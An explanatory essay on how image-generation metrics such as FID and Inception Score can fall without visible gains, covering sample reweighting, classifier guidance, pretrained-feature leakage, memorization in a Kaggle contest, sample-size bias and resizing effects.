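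If we count every generated image with a seat belt twice and every other image 0.889 times (0.8 divided by 0.9), seat belts make up 20% of the weighted set. The mean and standard deviation now match those of the real images, so the distance falls from 0.02 to zero, even though the images and the generator are unchanged.

Combinations of features matter too, and they can cost more. Suppose 10% of real images show a bow tie and a suit together, and the other 90% show neither. The generator puts a bow tie in 10% of its images and a suit in 10%, but independently, so only 1% have both. Each feature has the right frequency and contributes nothing by itself. The covariance matrices differ, though:

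$$\Sigma_r=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.09\\0.09&0.09\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_g=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0\\0&0.09\end{pmatrix}.$$

Putting these into the FID formula gives about 0.105, five times the seat belt's contribution. This contribution also disappears if images with both items get weight 10, images with exactly one get weight 0, and the rest get weight 1.11.

This fix would lower FID but introduce duplicates into the sample. About 2,500 of the 250,000 candidates would show both items, but a sample of 50,000 needs 5,000 such images, so each would appear twice on average.

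Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term "perceptual null space" for changes to a set of images that affect FID but that a person would not notice. Their experiments measure how large this space is.

### How far selection can lower FID

They trained StyleGAN2 separately on five datasets: FFHQ faces; LSUN cats, cars and places; and AFHQ-v2 dogs. The first experiment matched only the top predicted class (Top-1). They counted how many of 50,000 real images had each class as the top prediction, used those counts as quotas, and discarded any generated image whose class quota was already full. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70 on FFHQ, and by 8.4% to 11.3% across the five datasets.

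A fall of a tenth is hard to check by eye, so they designed a stronger test that tried to match all the fringe features at once. They generated 250,000 candidates and gave each one a weight $w_i$, starting from equal weights. The weighted mean is

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

with a weighted covariance to go with it. Gradient descent then adjusted the weights to make FID as small as possible. This took about 100,000 steps and 48 hours on one graphics processor, mostly spent on the matrix square root. Finally, they drew 50,000 images with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

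On faces, FID fell to 1.78. According to the paper, a 60% improvement would normally count as a major breakthrough and should be obvious in the images.

| Dataset | FID, random sample | FID, top class matched | FID, optimized weights | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | −63.0% | −41.8% | −9.4% | −10.7% |
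| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | −62.7% | −33.1% | −10.0% | −5.4% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The last four columns are for the optimized weights. The final three give the change in Fréchet distance when the features come from other networks, which the selection never used. FID does not reach zero because 250,000 weights cannot in general satisfy the 2.1 million conditions that the covariance matrix imposes. The fall is smallest for the dogs, perhaps because that experiment had only 25,000 candidates.

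The problem is in the Inception features, so replacing FID's comparison of means and covariances would not have stopped this selection. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares the same features without assuming that they follow a Gaussian, and in the paper the optimized weights also lowered KID on faces, by 87.5%. A version of KID that takes all the moments of the distribution into account fell by 88.1%.

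The third experiment tested how many classes must be matched to produce the effect. The researchers represented each image as a list of 1,000 entries, with ones for its $N$ most probable classes and zeros for the rest. They optimized the weights so that these lists had the same means and covariances in both sets. The means record how often each class appears among an image's top $N$, and the covariances record which classes appear together, as with the bow tie and the suit. FID fell steeply over the first few values of $N$ and levelled off slightly above the 1.78 that full matching had reached. Matching classes from the middle of each image's ranking had a much weaker effect. So a handful of top labels per image, without their probabilities, accounts for most of the reduction in FID.

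### Is a better mix of classes a real gain?

One defence of FID is that the selected sets really are closer to the data in one respect. If a fifth of the people in the dataset wear seat belts and the generator shows only half as many, its output misrepresents the data, and a metric of variety should penalize it. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) gives this defence some support. It compared FID with precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, the share of real images that the generator's range covers. On ImageNet, recall accounted for 94.9% of the variation in FID and precision for 69.0%. The two overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. If FID mostly tracks variety, improving variety is a legitimate way to lower it.

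I think this defence is right about the principle but doesn't go very far for seat belts on faces.

 

Recall measures coverage, and a generator that shows seat belts in 10% of its face images already covers them. How much a metric should penalize a wrong proportion is an open question. FID's penalty depends on how strongly a pattern activates an ImageNet classifier, so an error in the share of images with seat belts can outweigh an error in the faces.

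The choice of class labels during evaluation can also change FID, even when the generator stays the same. A generator that takes a class label as input produces images of whichever class the evaluator requests. Some evaluators draw 50,000 labels at random, which gives each ImageNet class about 50 images, with a standard deviation of about 7. Others request exactly 50 images per class. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) scored several generators both ways. With exactly 50 per class, FID fell from 1.42 to 1.29 for an earlier system called REPA, and from 1.28 to 1.13 for the paper's own model. The even split is closer to the training set, where 895 of the 1,000 classes have exactly 1,300 images.

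The choice of labels even changes which generator has the lower FID. With random labels, a rival called REPA-E scored 1.26 and the paper's model scored 1.28. With equal numbers per class, the paper's model scored 1.13 and REPA-E scored 1.15. The paper compares models fairly by scoring its rivals under the same rule as its own model, but comparing one model's random-label score with the other's equal-class score would show a lead of 0.13 that comes almost entirely from the labels.

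The images themselves are the best evidence of whether resampling made the faces more realistic, and unselected grids from before and after show no clear improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also compared the tenth of the candidates with the largest weights to the tenth with the smallest. Both groups contained realistic images and visible artifacts, in roughly the same proportions, so the optimizer evidently did not lower FID by discarding bad images. However, the researchers did not ask raters to confirm this, and grids are a poor test of variety. In the earlier seat belt example, a grid of 50 faces would contain about 5 seat belts before reweighting and 10 after, give or take two or three each time, and few viewers would count them.

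Measuring the Fréchet distance in other feature spaces is supposed to provide a check on FID. On faces, the distance in ResNet-50 features fell by 37.0%. A researcher who checked FID against ResNet-50 would have taken this as independent confirmation, even though ResNet-50 and the Inception network used for FID were trained on the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. The distance fell by 12.7% in the features of SwAV, which learned without class labels, and by 4.3% in those of CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

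The 4.3% fall in CLIP distance might mean that the images did not improve, but CLIP distance may also be less sensitive to improvement. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues anticipate this objection. They point to a comparison of StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, a generator with more distorted faces, where CLIP distance differed by about 40% in StyleGAN2's favour. CLIP distance can therefore respond to quality, but the two architectures produce plainly different faces, so the comparison doesn't establish what a fall of a few percent means.

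Reweighting also cannot repair a defect that every image shares. Suppose, for illustration, that 2.60 of the CLIP distance of 2.76 on faces came from some trace present in all of StyleGAN2's images, and only 0.16 from wrong proportions. Perfect proportions would then lower the distance by just 6%, and the observed fall of 0.12 would be three quarters of the most that reweighting could achieve. Optimizing the weights directly for CLIP distance would test this, but the paper optimized them only for Inception's outputs.

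The choice of CLIP model also weakens the control. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used a small version, ViT-B/32. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that this version agreed poorly with human ratings, while a larger CLIP model and DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a very large image collection, agreed much better on datasets other than ImageNet.

Veeramacheneni and colleagues repeated the face experiment with DINOv2 as the control. Their optimized weights lowered FID from 4.28 to 2.03, or 52.5%, while the distance in DINOv2 features fell by only 1.5%. A distance computed from wavelet coefficients of the pixels, with no trained network, rose by 17.8%. The problem of shared defects also applies to DINOv2, but it is a better control than the earlier one, and the two results agree.

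For faces, there is good evidence that individual images became no more realistic, and any gain in variety was probably small and narrow. The evidence is less clear for cats and places, where CLIP distance fell by about 11%. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues acknowledge that the results may have improved in some minor way, and conclude only that the vast majority of the fall in FID was in the perceptual null space.

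### DDPM and StyleSwin

Nobody publishes a generator after reweighting its samples for 48 hours, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still trust FID for several purposes. In their view, a large FID reliably indicates failed training, and improvements from tuning a model's settings generally correspond to better images. They base this on conversations with people who have trained over 10,000 generative models between them, which is informal but not negligible evidence. They expect FID to mislead in comparisons of substantially different architectures or training methods, because one may happen to reproduce the fringe features better.

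Veeramacheneni and colleagues appear to have found such a case when they compared DDPM, an early diffusion model, with StyleSwin, a transformer-based GAN, on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ and pictures of churches.

| Dataset | Generator | FID | DINOv2 distance | Wavelet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | DDPM | 19.10 | 341.8 | 4.70 |
| CelebA-HQ | StyleSwin | 23.26 | 255.4 | 1.53 |
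| LSUN Church | DDPM | 9.48 | 454.4 | 3.55 |
| LSUN Church | StyleSwin | 3.19 | 436.0 | 2.84 |

StyleSwin scores better than DDPM on churches by all three distances. On faces, DDPM scores better by FID but worse by the other two. The researchers then counted Inception-v3's top predicted classes. On faces, DDPM's classes matched those of the real photographs more closely than StyleSwin's did, while on churches the two generators had similar class distributions. They conclude that the class match explains DDPM's better FID on faces.

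This fits the resampling experiments, but it is weaker evidence because nobody resampled StyleSwin's faces to match the Top-1 quotas, which would show whether its FID drops below DDPM's. Its FID would have to fall by 18%, more than Top-1 matching achieved on any of the five StyleGAN2 datasets, though StyleSwin's classes may have been further from the quotas to begin with. The evidence that StyleSwin's faces are better is also limited to the other two metrics and the researchers' own judgment, since their user studies did not compare these two models.

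*StyleSwin* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) gives another reason for caution. It reports an FID of 3.25 on CelebA-HQ at the same resolution, about a seventh of the 23.26 in the later comparison. For churches, the two papers nearly agree, at 2.95 and 3.19. Such a large gap on only one dataset suggests that the face evaluations differed, perhaps in the reference photographs or in how the researchers prepared the images. The same difference could have shifted StyleSwin's predicted classes, so the poor class match might come from the evaluation set-up and not the generator.

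## Can a pretrained network used in training inflate FID by accident?

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID deliberately, by selecting images whose class responses matched those of the real data. A generator can come to match them by accident if an ImageNet classifier is used to train it, filter its data or steer its sampling. Such a classifier responds to seat belts and bow ties, as Inception-v3 does, because both learned the same 1,000 labels. If training with the classifier pushes the generator to match the real data's responses, FID falls too. Researchers who added the classifier to speed up training would see a better score but could not tell from it that this had happened.

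### A discriminator that sees ImageNet features

*Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-documented case, the Projected GAN. An ordinary discriminator learns image features from scratch, but a Projected GAN first passes every image through a frozen pretrained network. Four small discriminators then classify the activations from four of that network's layers as real or generated. Fixed random layers mix the activations beforehand to keep the discriminators from relying on a few prominent features. The researchers avoided Inception as the frozen network because it would correlate too strongly with FID, but the network they chose, EfficientNet-Lite1, is also an ImageNet classifier.

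The earlier seat belt example shows how the class cues get through. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator assigns features $y$ the probability

$$D^*(y)=\frac{p_{\text{real}}(y)}{p_{\text{real}}(y)+p_{\text{gen}}(y)}$$

of coming from a real image. If 20% of real images and 10% of generated ones contain a seat belt, this is 0.2/0.3, or 67%, for an image with a belt and 0.8/1.7, or 47%, for an image without one. The generator gains by making more seat belts until both shares are 20%, when the discriminator is at 50% either way and the pressure disappears. Sauer and colleagues prove the general version: at the optimum, the generator reproduces the real distribution of the projected features.

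Real training moves toward that optimum but stops well short of it. On LSUN churches, the full method cut the Fréchet distance at EfficientNet's four layers by 74% to 87%, compared with the same kind of GAN using an ordinary discriminator. FID fell by a similar amount, 76%, even though Inception wasn't used in training. Using pretrained features doesn't always lower FID, however. Without the mixing layers, the four discriminators made FID 15% worse than the baseline, and a discriminator on the deepest layer alone made it five times as high.

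### Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 on faces

Sauer and colleagues got their best results when they applied the method to FastGAN, a generator designed to train quickly. On FFHQ faces, FastGAN alone reached an FID of 12.69. Projected FastGAN reached 3.39 after training on 7.1 million images (counting repeats), while StyleGAN2 reached 3.62 after 25 million.

The faces looked worse than the FID suggested. The paper reports wrong proportions and artifacts "even at state-of-the-art FID". On close-ups of animals, it found "floating heads", well-drawn animals that look like cutouts on a blurry or bland background. It suggests this happens because classifiers lose little accuracy without the background, so their features do little to push the generator toward realistic backgrounds. According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, the paper's human preference study found that Projected FastGAN tended to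 produce worse and less diverse faces than StyleGAN2, despite the large improvements in FID.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then trained their own Projected FastGAN and compared it with StyleGAN2 at roughly equal FID and similar recall. In unselected samples, Projected FastGAN's faces were much more distorted. StyleGAN2 also did better on CLIP distance, scoring about 40% lower. If this was the same StyleGAN2 as in their resampling experiments, which had a CLIP distance of 2.76, Projected FastGAN's was about 4.6. They conclude that Projected FastGAN's FID is lower than it should be, and that ImageNet information probably leaked from the pretrained network into the generator.

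The evidence for the first conclusion is good, but the second is harder to establish. FID may be insensitive to distorted faces, and would then overrate any generator with that fault, whatever network was used to train it. A leak would mean, more specifically, that Projected FastGAN reproduces the real mix of fringe features more closely than a generator of its quality should. Counting the top predicted classes would test this, but the paper doesn't report those counts for Projected FastGAN.

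One of Sauer and colleagues' experiments is evidence against a simple leak of class labels. They trained Projected GANs on images of churches with different frozen networks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels gave an FID of 4.40, while one trained on images and captions by CLIP's method gave 3.80. Both are lower than the 8.43 that FastGAN gave without projection, so ImageNet labels were not needed for much of the improvement. More accurate ImageNet classifiers did not give lower FIDs either. EfficientNet-Lite1 gave the lowest, 1.65, while a far larger and more accurate vision transformer gave 12.38. The experiment compares these generators only by FID, so human ratings of them would still be useful.

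There is also a good case that pretrained features improve the generator itself. Sauer and colleagues tracked samples from the same noise during training and saw the overall structure of a church appear directly, whereas in the other GANs it emerged gradually from patches of texture. They attribute the lower FIDs mainly to greater variety, as measured by recall, and describe image quality on churches as similar to StyleGAN's. They also report that other metrics ranked the generators in the same order as FID. Most of those metrics also use features from ImageNet classifiers, but one uses features from SwAV.

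Their most striking result is about speed. On churches, Projected FastGAN reached an FID of 3.18 after 1.1 million images, in under three hours. StyleGAN2 took 88 million images and five days to reach 3.39. But this speed-up is measured by how soon each model reaches a given FID, so any leak would make it look larger than it is. The low FIDs on paintings and Pokémon, which look little like ImageNet photographs, don't rule out a leak, just as low FIDs on faces wouldn't.

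### Steering the sampler with a classifier

A classifier can also intervene after training. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance for diffusion models in 2021. At each denoising step, the model estimates the noise $\epsilon(z,c)$ in the current noisy image $z$, given the class $c$, and guidance changes this estimate to

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,c) - w\,\sigma\,\nabla_z \log p(c|z),$$

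where $p(c|z)$ is the classifier's probability for the requested class, $\sigma$ is the noise level and $w$ sets the strength. The sampler then draws images roughly in proportion to $p(z|c)\,p(c|z)^w$. An image that the classifier recognizes with probability 0.9 gains a factor of 1.8 over one at 0.5 when $w=1$, and a factor of about 10 when $w=4$.

This resembles Barratt and Sharma's attack on IS, except that the diffusion model keeps pulling the sample back toward plausible images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, therefore asked whether guidance improves IS and FID simply because it is adversarial to image classifiers. To find out, they removed the classifier. They trained one network both with class labels and, on a random share of the examples, without them, then sampled with

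$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(z,c) - w\,\epsilon(z).$$

This exaggerates the difference that the label makes to the estimate. On ImageNet at 128×128, with 256 sampling steps, it gave these scores:

| Guidance strength $w$ | FID | IS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model had an FID of 2.97, so the classifier-free version did at least as well. The classifier-free version runs the network twice per step. With half as many steps, which makes the compute comparable, its best FID was 3.02. The improvement therefore doesn't require following a classifier's gradient.

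This doesn't show that classifier guidance is free of adversarial effects, because two methods can reach similar scores in different ways. Classifier-free guidance also doesn't entirely remove the classifier. If the network's estimates were exact, $\epsilon(z,c)-\epsilon(z)$ would be a scaled gradient of the classifier that Bayes' rule derives from the generator, $p(c|z)\propto p(z|c)/p(z)$. Ho and Salimans correctly point out that real estimates come from an unconstrained network, and that their difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier. But a direction can raise a classifier's confidence without being its exact gradient.

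Guidance can also inflate IS without any adversarial effect, because it favours images that are easy to classify and IS is designed to score those highly. At $w=4$, IS is far above that of real ImageNet photographs, but the samples are less varied and FID is three times as bad as without guidance. Ho and Salimans also noticed saturated colours in strongly guided samples. The improvement in FID at $w=0.3$ is harder to dismiss, but they did not check it with human ratings or a different feature space.

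Another test is to use guidance from a robust classifier, whose gradients contain fewer of the invisible patterns that fool networks. If those patterns caused the better FIDs, guidance by an ordinary classifier should score better. On CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* found that the robust classifier scored better at every strength it tried, but the differences were tiny. FID was 7.67 without guidance, 7.65 with an ordinary classifier and 7.58 with a robust one, a range of about 1.2%. Retraining with another random seed can change FID by that much.

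*GradCheck* (2024) found a much larger gap. Guidance by a robust classifier gave an FID 100 points lower than guidance by a non-robust one, and the guiding classifier recognized the requested class over 80 percentage points more often. The non-robust classifier's gradients were unstable from step to step, so the resulting images usually weren't classified as the requested class, even by that classifier. *NatADiff* (2025) uses guidance to produce adversarial images on purpose. Stronger guidance caused more misclassifications, but when the guiding network was ViT-H, a large vision transformer, too much guidance lowered IS, apparently because the samples stopped resembling natural images.

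Adversarial patterns seem unlikely to explain most of the FID improvement from guidance. Researchers could test this directly by asking people to compare classifier-guided and classifier-free images at equal FID and IS. If the classifier-guided images looked worse, part of their score would come from adversarial patterns affecting the metric's network.

### Filtering the training data

*Instance Selection for GANs* (DeVries, Drozdzal and Taylor, 2020) proposed using a pretrained network's features to identify unusual images and remove them from the dataset before training. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that curating data with ImageNet classifiers can distort FID much as a pretrained discriminator can, but they don't test this idea.

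Filtering the training data could raise or lower FID. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in the full dataset, and the filter keeps only the middle half, which has a standard deviation of about 0.38. If FID uses the full dataset as its reference, that feature would add $(1-0.38)^2\approx0.39$ to the score even for a generator that copied the filtered data perfectly. If FID still fell, easier training or a better match on other features must have more than made up for the lost variety. The penalty disappears if the researcher also computes the reference from the filtered images, because the reference then has the same narrower spread. A useful experiment would train one generator on images filtered by an ImageNet classifier and another on images filtered by a network trained without ImageNet labels, removing the same share of images each time, and score both against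 the full dataset.

### Does training with DINOv2 features compromise DINOv2 distance?

Several recent generators are trained with pretrained networks other than ImageNet classifiers. REPA (representation alignment) pulls a generator's internal activations toward a pretrained network's features, typically those of DINOv2. With a representation autoencoder (RAE), the generator produces such features directly, and a decoder turns them into pixels. Drifting models, a 2026 family that generates images in one step, compare generated and real images in a pretrained feature space during training. Such training could undermine DINOv2 distance as an independent check on FID, which is how Veeramacheneni and colleagues used it in their face experiment.

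*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* measured many of these systems in six feature spaces. The table shows the six ratios that FDr^6 averages, so real validation images would score 1 in every column. SiT and JiT are diffusion-type generators. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, MAE was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP2 was trained on images and text, as CLIP was.

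| Generator | Inception | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiT-XL/2 | 1.26 | 2.02 | 7.89 | 5.62 | 16.14 | 17.69 |
| SiT-XL/2 with REPA | 0.85 | 1.22 | 4.27 | 3.85 | 9.87 | 12.65 |
| RAE-XL | 0.69 | 1.79 | 2.11 | 3.30 | 3.79 | 7.87 |
| JiT-L | 1.54 | 3.49 | 6.10 | 8.07 | 19.37 | 25.82 |
| Drift-L (pixels) | 0.85 | 0.73 | 6.33 | 6.51 | 22.13 | 26.49 |

The two SiT rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, since the generators have the same architecture and size. With REPA, the distance fell by 46% in DINOv2 features and by 28% to 40% in the other five feature spaces. A leak would make the DINOv2 distance fall most, as it did, but the other falls are too large for a leak to explain the whole improvement. When the same paper trained a different generator directly on DINOv2 distance, that distance fell by 79%, while the CLIP distance, which was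 not used in training, fell by 32%. REPA's improvement is much more even across feature spaces. Some of it may come from the sampler, because the REPA version applied guidance during only part of the sampling process.

In a wider comparison, the paper divides multi-step generators that work in a compressed latent space into six that learned from pretrained features and five that did not. All six have a lower DINOv2 distance than any of the five, while the two groups overlap in each of the other feature spaces. This pattern is only suggestive of a leak from the pretrained features into the metric, because the systems differ in many other ways.

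RAE-XL has the lowest DINOv2 distance of any generator in the paper that was not trained on a Fréchet distance, but REPA-E, a later relative of REPA, is closer to real images in ConvNeXt, MAE and CLIP features. Comparing the two by DINOv2 distance would therefore favour RAE-XL, which generates images from the same kind of features. However, RAE-XL also does very well in SigLIP2 features, which suggests a broader improvement, or at least something that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 have in common.

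Drift-L looks much more like a case of leakage. Compared with JiT-L, which is about the same size and also generates pixels directly, its Inception distance is 45% lower and its ConvNeXt distance is 79% lower. In ConvNeXt features, its images are closer to the training set than real validation photographs are. But in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and CLIP features, it does slightly worse than JiT-L. Its advantage is therefore concentrated in Inception and the copy of ConvNeXt used here, both of which were trained to classify ImageNet. If drifting used a ConvNeXt during training, the leak would be direct. We can't tell from these distances alone whether it did, and Drift-L's roughly 19% advantage in MAE features needs some other explanation.

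### Separating the real gain from the leak

Sauer and colleagues changed only the pretrained network, but they compared the results by FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not rely on FID alone, but the two generators they compared had different architectures. A better experiment would train the same generator on the same data with several discriminators: an ordinary one, one using an ImageNet classifier, and one using a network with the classifier's architecture but trained without ImageNet labels. People who did not know which discriminator had been used would then rate the images for realism, and variety would be checked separately.

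Those ratings would also give an estimate of the leak's size. FastGAN's FID on faces was 12.69, and projection lowered it by 9.30, to 3.39. Suppose raters judged an early snapshot of Projected FastGAN to be as good and as varied as the finished FastGAN, and that snapshot had an FID of 8. FID would have fallen by 4.69, about half of the total drop, without any improvement that the raters could see.

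Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' resampling method could show whether class cues were responsible. A researcher would reweight the images of both generators until their top predicted classes matched the real data equally well, then compute FID again. If most of the 4.69-point gap disappeared, the generator had mainly learned the right mix of ImageNet classes from the pretrained network. If the gap remained, some other property of the features would be the cause. For generators trained with DINOv2, the same comparison would need a version of REPA aligned to a different network, with DINOv2 distance measured on both generators.

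## Do copying, sample selection and image processing change the scores?

A generator can also get excellent scores by copying its training images. FID usually compares generated images with the training set, so a generator that output training images at random would match the set's mean and covariance and have an FID of zero, apart from sampling error. Inception Score doesn't use real images for comparison, so copies score the same as the originals. Neither metric detects copying, because neither compares individual generated images with individual training images.

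### The Kaggle dog competition

*On Training Sample Memorization* (Bai, Raffel and Lin, 2021) describes a two-month competition that offered prize money for a low FID. It was held on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants trained a generator on 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs, with nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access, and submitted 10,000 images of 64×64 pixels. The 924 teams sent in more than 11,000 entries, and the top five teams won $2,000 each.

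The organizers expected copying, so they multiplied FID by a penalty $m_\tau$ and called the result the Memorization-Informed FID:

$$\mathrm{MiFID}=m_\tau\cdot\mathrm{FID},\qquad m_\tau=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{s+\epsilon}&\text{if } s<\tau\\[6pt]1&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ is the memorization distance. For each generated image, the program finds the training image with the most similar features and takes one minus their cosine similarity, and $s$ is the average over all generated images. Exact copies give $s=0$, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An entry with an FID of 10 and an $s$ of 0.05 has a MiFID of about 200 if $\tau$ is above 0.05. An entry with $s$ just above $\tau$ gets no penalty, so a copier can avoid it by altering the images just enough to raise $s$ above $\tau$.

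The organizers therefore set $\tau$ after entries had closed. They roughly labelled some entries as copied or legitimate, then looked for the feature network and threshold that best separated the two groups. Their published formula, $\min_\tau\sum(s-\tau)^2$, doesn't use the labels. The $\tau$ that minimizes it is the average distance, and the minimum measures how widely the distances are spread. The formula still led them to NASNet, another ImageNet classifier, whose distances covered twice the range of Inception's and separated the groups well, with a little overlap. Entrants could appeal against a penalty, and reviewers read code to catch copiers who hadn't been penalized.

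Some competitors cropped or blended the training photographs, or added noise to them. Others trained a network to output a particular photograph for each input code, or passed the photographs through an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs an image and so changes it slightly. The most elaborate method used what looked like a GAN. The entrant trained the discriminator on only the training images until all it could do was recognize them, then froze it and trained the generator to satisfy it, with one input code per photograph. These "memorization GANs" were among the highest-scoring entries, and the organizers banned them after a long debate.

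Reviewers labelled the 1,000 top-ranked entries by hand, but the paper doesn't give the total number that memorized. It refers in one place to "all 500 legitimate models", which would make half of the thousand illegitimate, and in another to the "top 500" legitimate entries, which means there may have been more than 500. Almost all the entries that the organizers removed were deliberately designed to memorize.

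Bai and colleagues also argue that the generators in legitimate entries memorize training images without their makers intending it. Among these entries, FID and memorization distance had a correlation above 0.95, so the generators with better FIDs made images closer to the training photographs. This correlation could also arise without memorization, because a realistic new dog is closer to some training photograph than a shapeless blob is. Bai and colleagues reply that the correlation stays high among the top 100 teams, where people can barely see differences in quality. But they write in the caption to their sample images that quality visibly declines between rank 1 and rank 100. A better test would measure $s$ for real dog photographs outside the training set. A generator whose images lie closer to the training set than those photographs do is probably copying.

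The public leaderboard used Inception and the final one used NASNet. Across all 1,675 final entries, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, but the top 500 legitimate entries moved by an average of 94.7 places. Two unrelated rankings of 500 entries would differ by about 167 places on average. Only one entry made the top five on both leaderboards. The final leaderboard also used additional dog photographs as reference, so the change of network may not explain all the movement.

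### Why does FID depend on the number of images?

Even a perfect generator has an FID above zero, because the evaluator sees only a sample of its output. Suppose a feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the generator's true mean matches the real one. The average over $N$ images will miss that mean by a little, and the squared miss is $\sigma^2/N$ on average. Misses in either direction raise FID, so they don't cancel out. Errors in the estimated covariance also raise it. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, write the expected score as

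$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FID}_N]=\mathrm{FID}_\infty+\frac{K}{N}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{N^2}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ is the score with unlimited images and $K$ depends on the generator.

*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) estimates $K$ for a version of LlamaGen, which builds an image from a sequence of discrete codes. With 50 images requested from each ImageNet class, $K$ is 28,652. The bias is therefore 0.57 at 50,000 images and 2.87 at 10,000. The measured FID of 5.203 corresponds to an $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ of 4.63. At 50,000 images, the mean adds less than 0.002 to the bias. If ImageNet's training photographs had a similar $K$, a generator that copied them at random would score around 0.6, better than the 1.68 for real validation photographs.

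The bias depends on how widely a generator's features spread, not on the quality of its images, so a more varied generator tends to have a larger bias. As a result, the number of images can change which generator ranks higher. Suppose generator A has an $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$ of 4.0 and a $K$ of 50,000, while generator B has 4.4 and 20,000. At 50,000 images A scores 5.0 and B scores 4.8. At 100,000 images A scores 4.5 and B scores 4.6. Chong and Forsyth found a real case in which the number of images determined which of two DCGANs (an early type of GAN) had the lower FID. The two had the same architecture but were trained separately.

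Their remedy is to extrapolate from FID scores at different sample sizes. The evaluator generates 50,000 images, computes FID for 15 subsets of different sizes, from 5,000 upward, plots the results against $1/N$ and fits a straight line. The line's value at $1/N=0$ estimates $\mathrm{FID}_\infty$. In a test, they used 50,000 images and closely predicted the FID of 100,000. Replacing random noise vectors with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills space more evenly, made the scores steadier, reducing the standard deviation of BigGAN's FID over 50 repeats from 0.056 to 0.042.

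Inception Score has the opposite bias. The predicted classes are less evenly spread in a small sample than in a large one, so the batch entropy and the score come out too low. Chong and Forsyth extrapolate IS the same way.

They conclude that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed number of images, which seems too strong. The very different slopes they plot belong to generators of different datasets, which nobody would compare by FID anyway. If two ImageNet generators had values of $K$ near LlamaGen's that differed by 10%, the bias would shift the gap between their scores by about 0.06 at 50,000 images, which matters if the gap is 0.1 but not if it is 2.

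### Resizing and compression

Inception-v3 usually takes images of 299×299 pixels, so the evaluation program has to resize images of any other size. Shrinking a 1,024-pixel face to 299 pixels replaces each stretch of about 3.4 pixels with one. Proper resizing first averages over a neighbourhood wide enough to include all of them. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the common TensorFlow and PyTorch implementations of FID used a neighbourhood of fixed width, however much they shrank the image. They skipped some of the detail, which caused aliasing, visible as jagged edges and noisy-looking hair.

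The table gives FIDs for FFHQ faces. PIL is a Python image library that adjusts the filter's width correctly. The first column of numbers compares real photographs with the same photographs resized differently. The second compares StyleGAN2's faces, resized by each method, with real photographs resized with PIL's bicubic filter. The last compares StyleGAN2's faces with real photographs resized by the same method.

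| Resizing method | Real faces against themselves | StyleGAN2, different methods | StyleGAN2, same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Processing the real and generated images differently can more than double the FID of an unchanged generator. This happens easily if a researcher downloads someone else's reference statistics and processes the generated images with different software. When both sets are resized with the same method, the differences are much smaller, but the crudest method gives the lowest FID, perhaps because it destroys detail that would have revealed the generator's mistakes. On MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, FID fell from 65.32 with the best method to 55.09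 with the worst.

Resizing also affects training. Parmar and colleagues shrank FFHQ to 256 pixels by several methods and trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version. The carefully resized version gave an average FID of 6.21, and the crudest gave 4.82, even though its training images contained visible artifacts that the generator could imitate. They suggest that careful resizing preserves more detail, which makes the data harder to model. A lower FID on a cruder dataset is therefore weak evidence that a generator makes better faces.

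JPEG compression has an even larger effect. It discards fine detail and colour information that people rarely notice. Yet saving real 256-pixel faces at PIL's default quality of 75 gave them an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed originals, while StyleGAN2's generated faces score about 3. A mismatch in compression is large enough to explain the two FIDs for StyleSwin on celebrity faces, 3.25 and 23.26, though that is only a guess.

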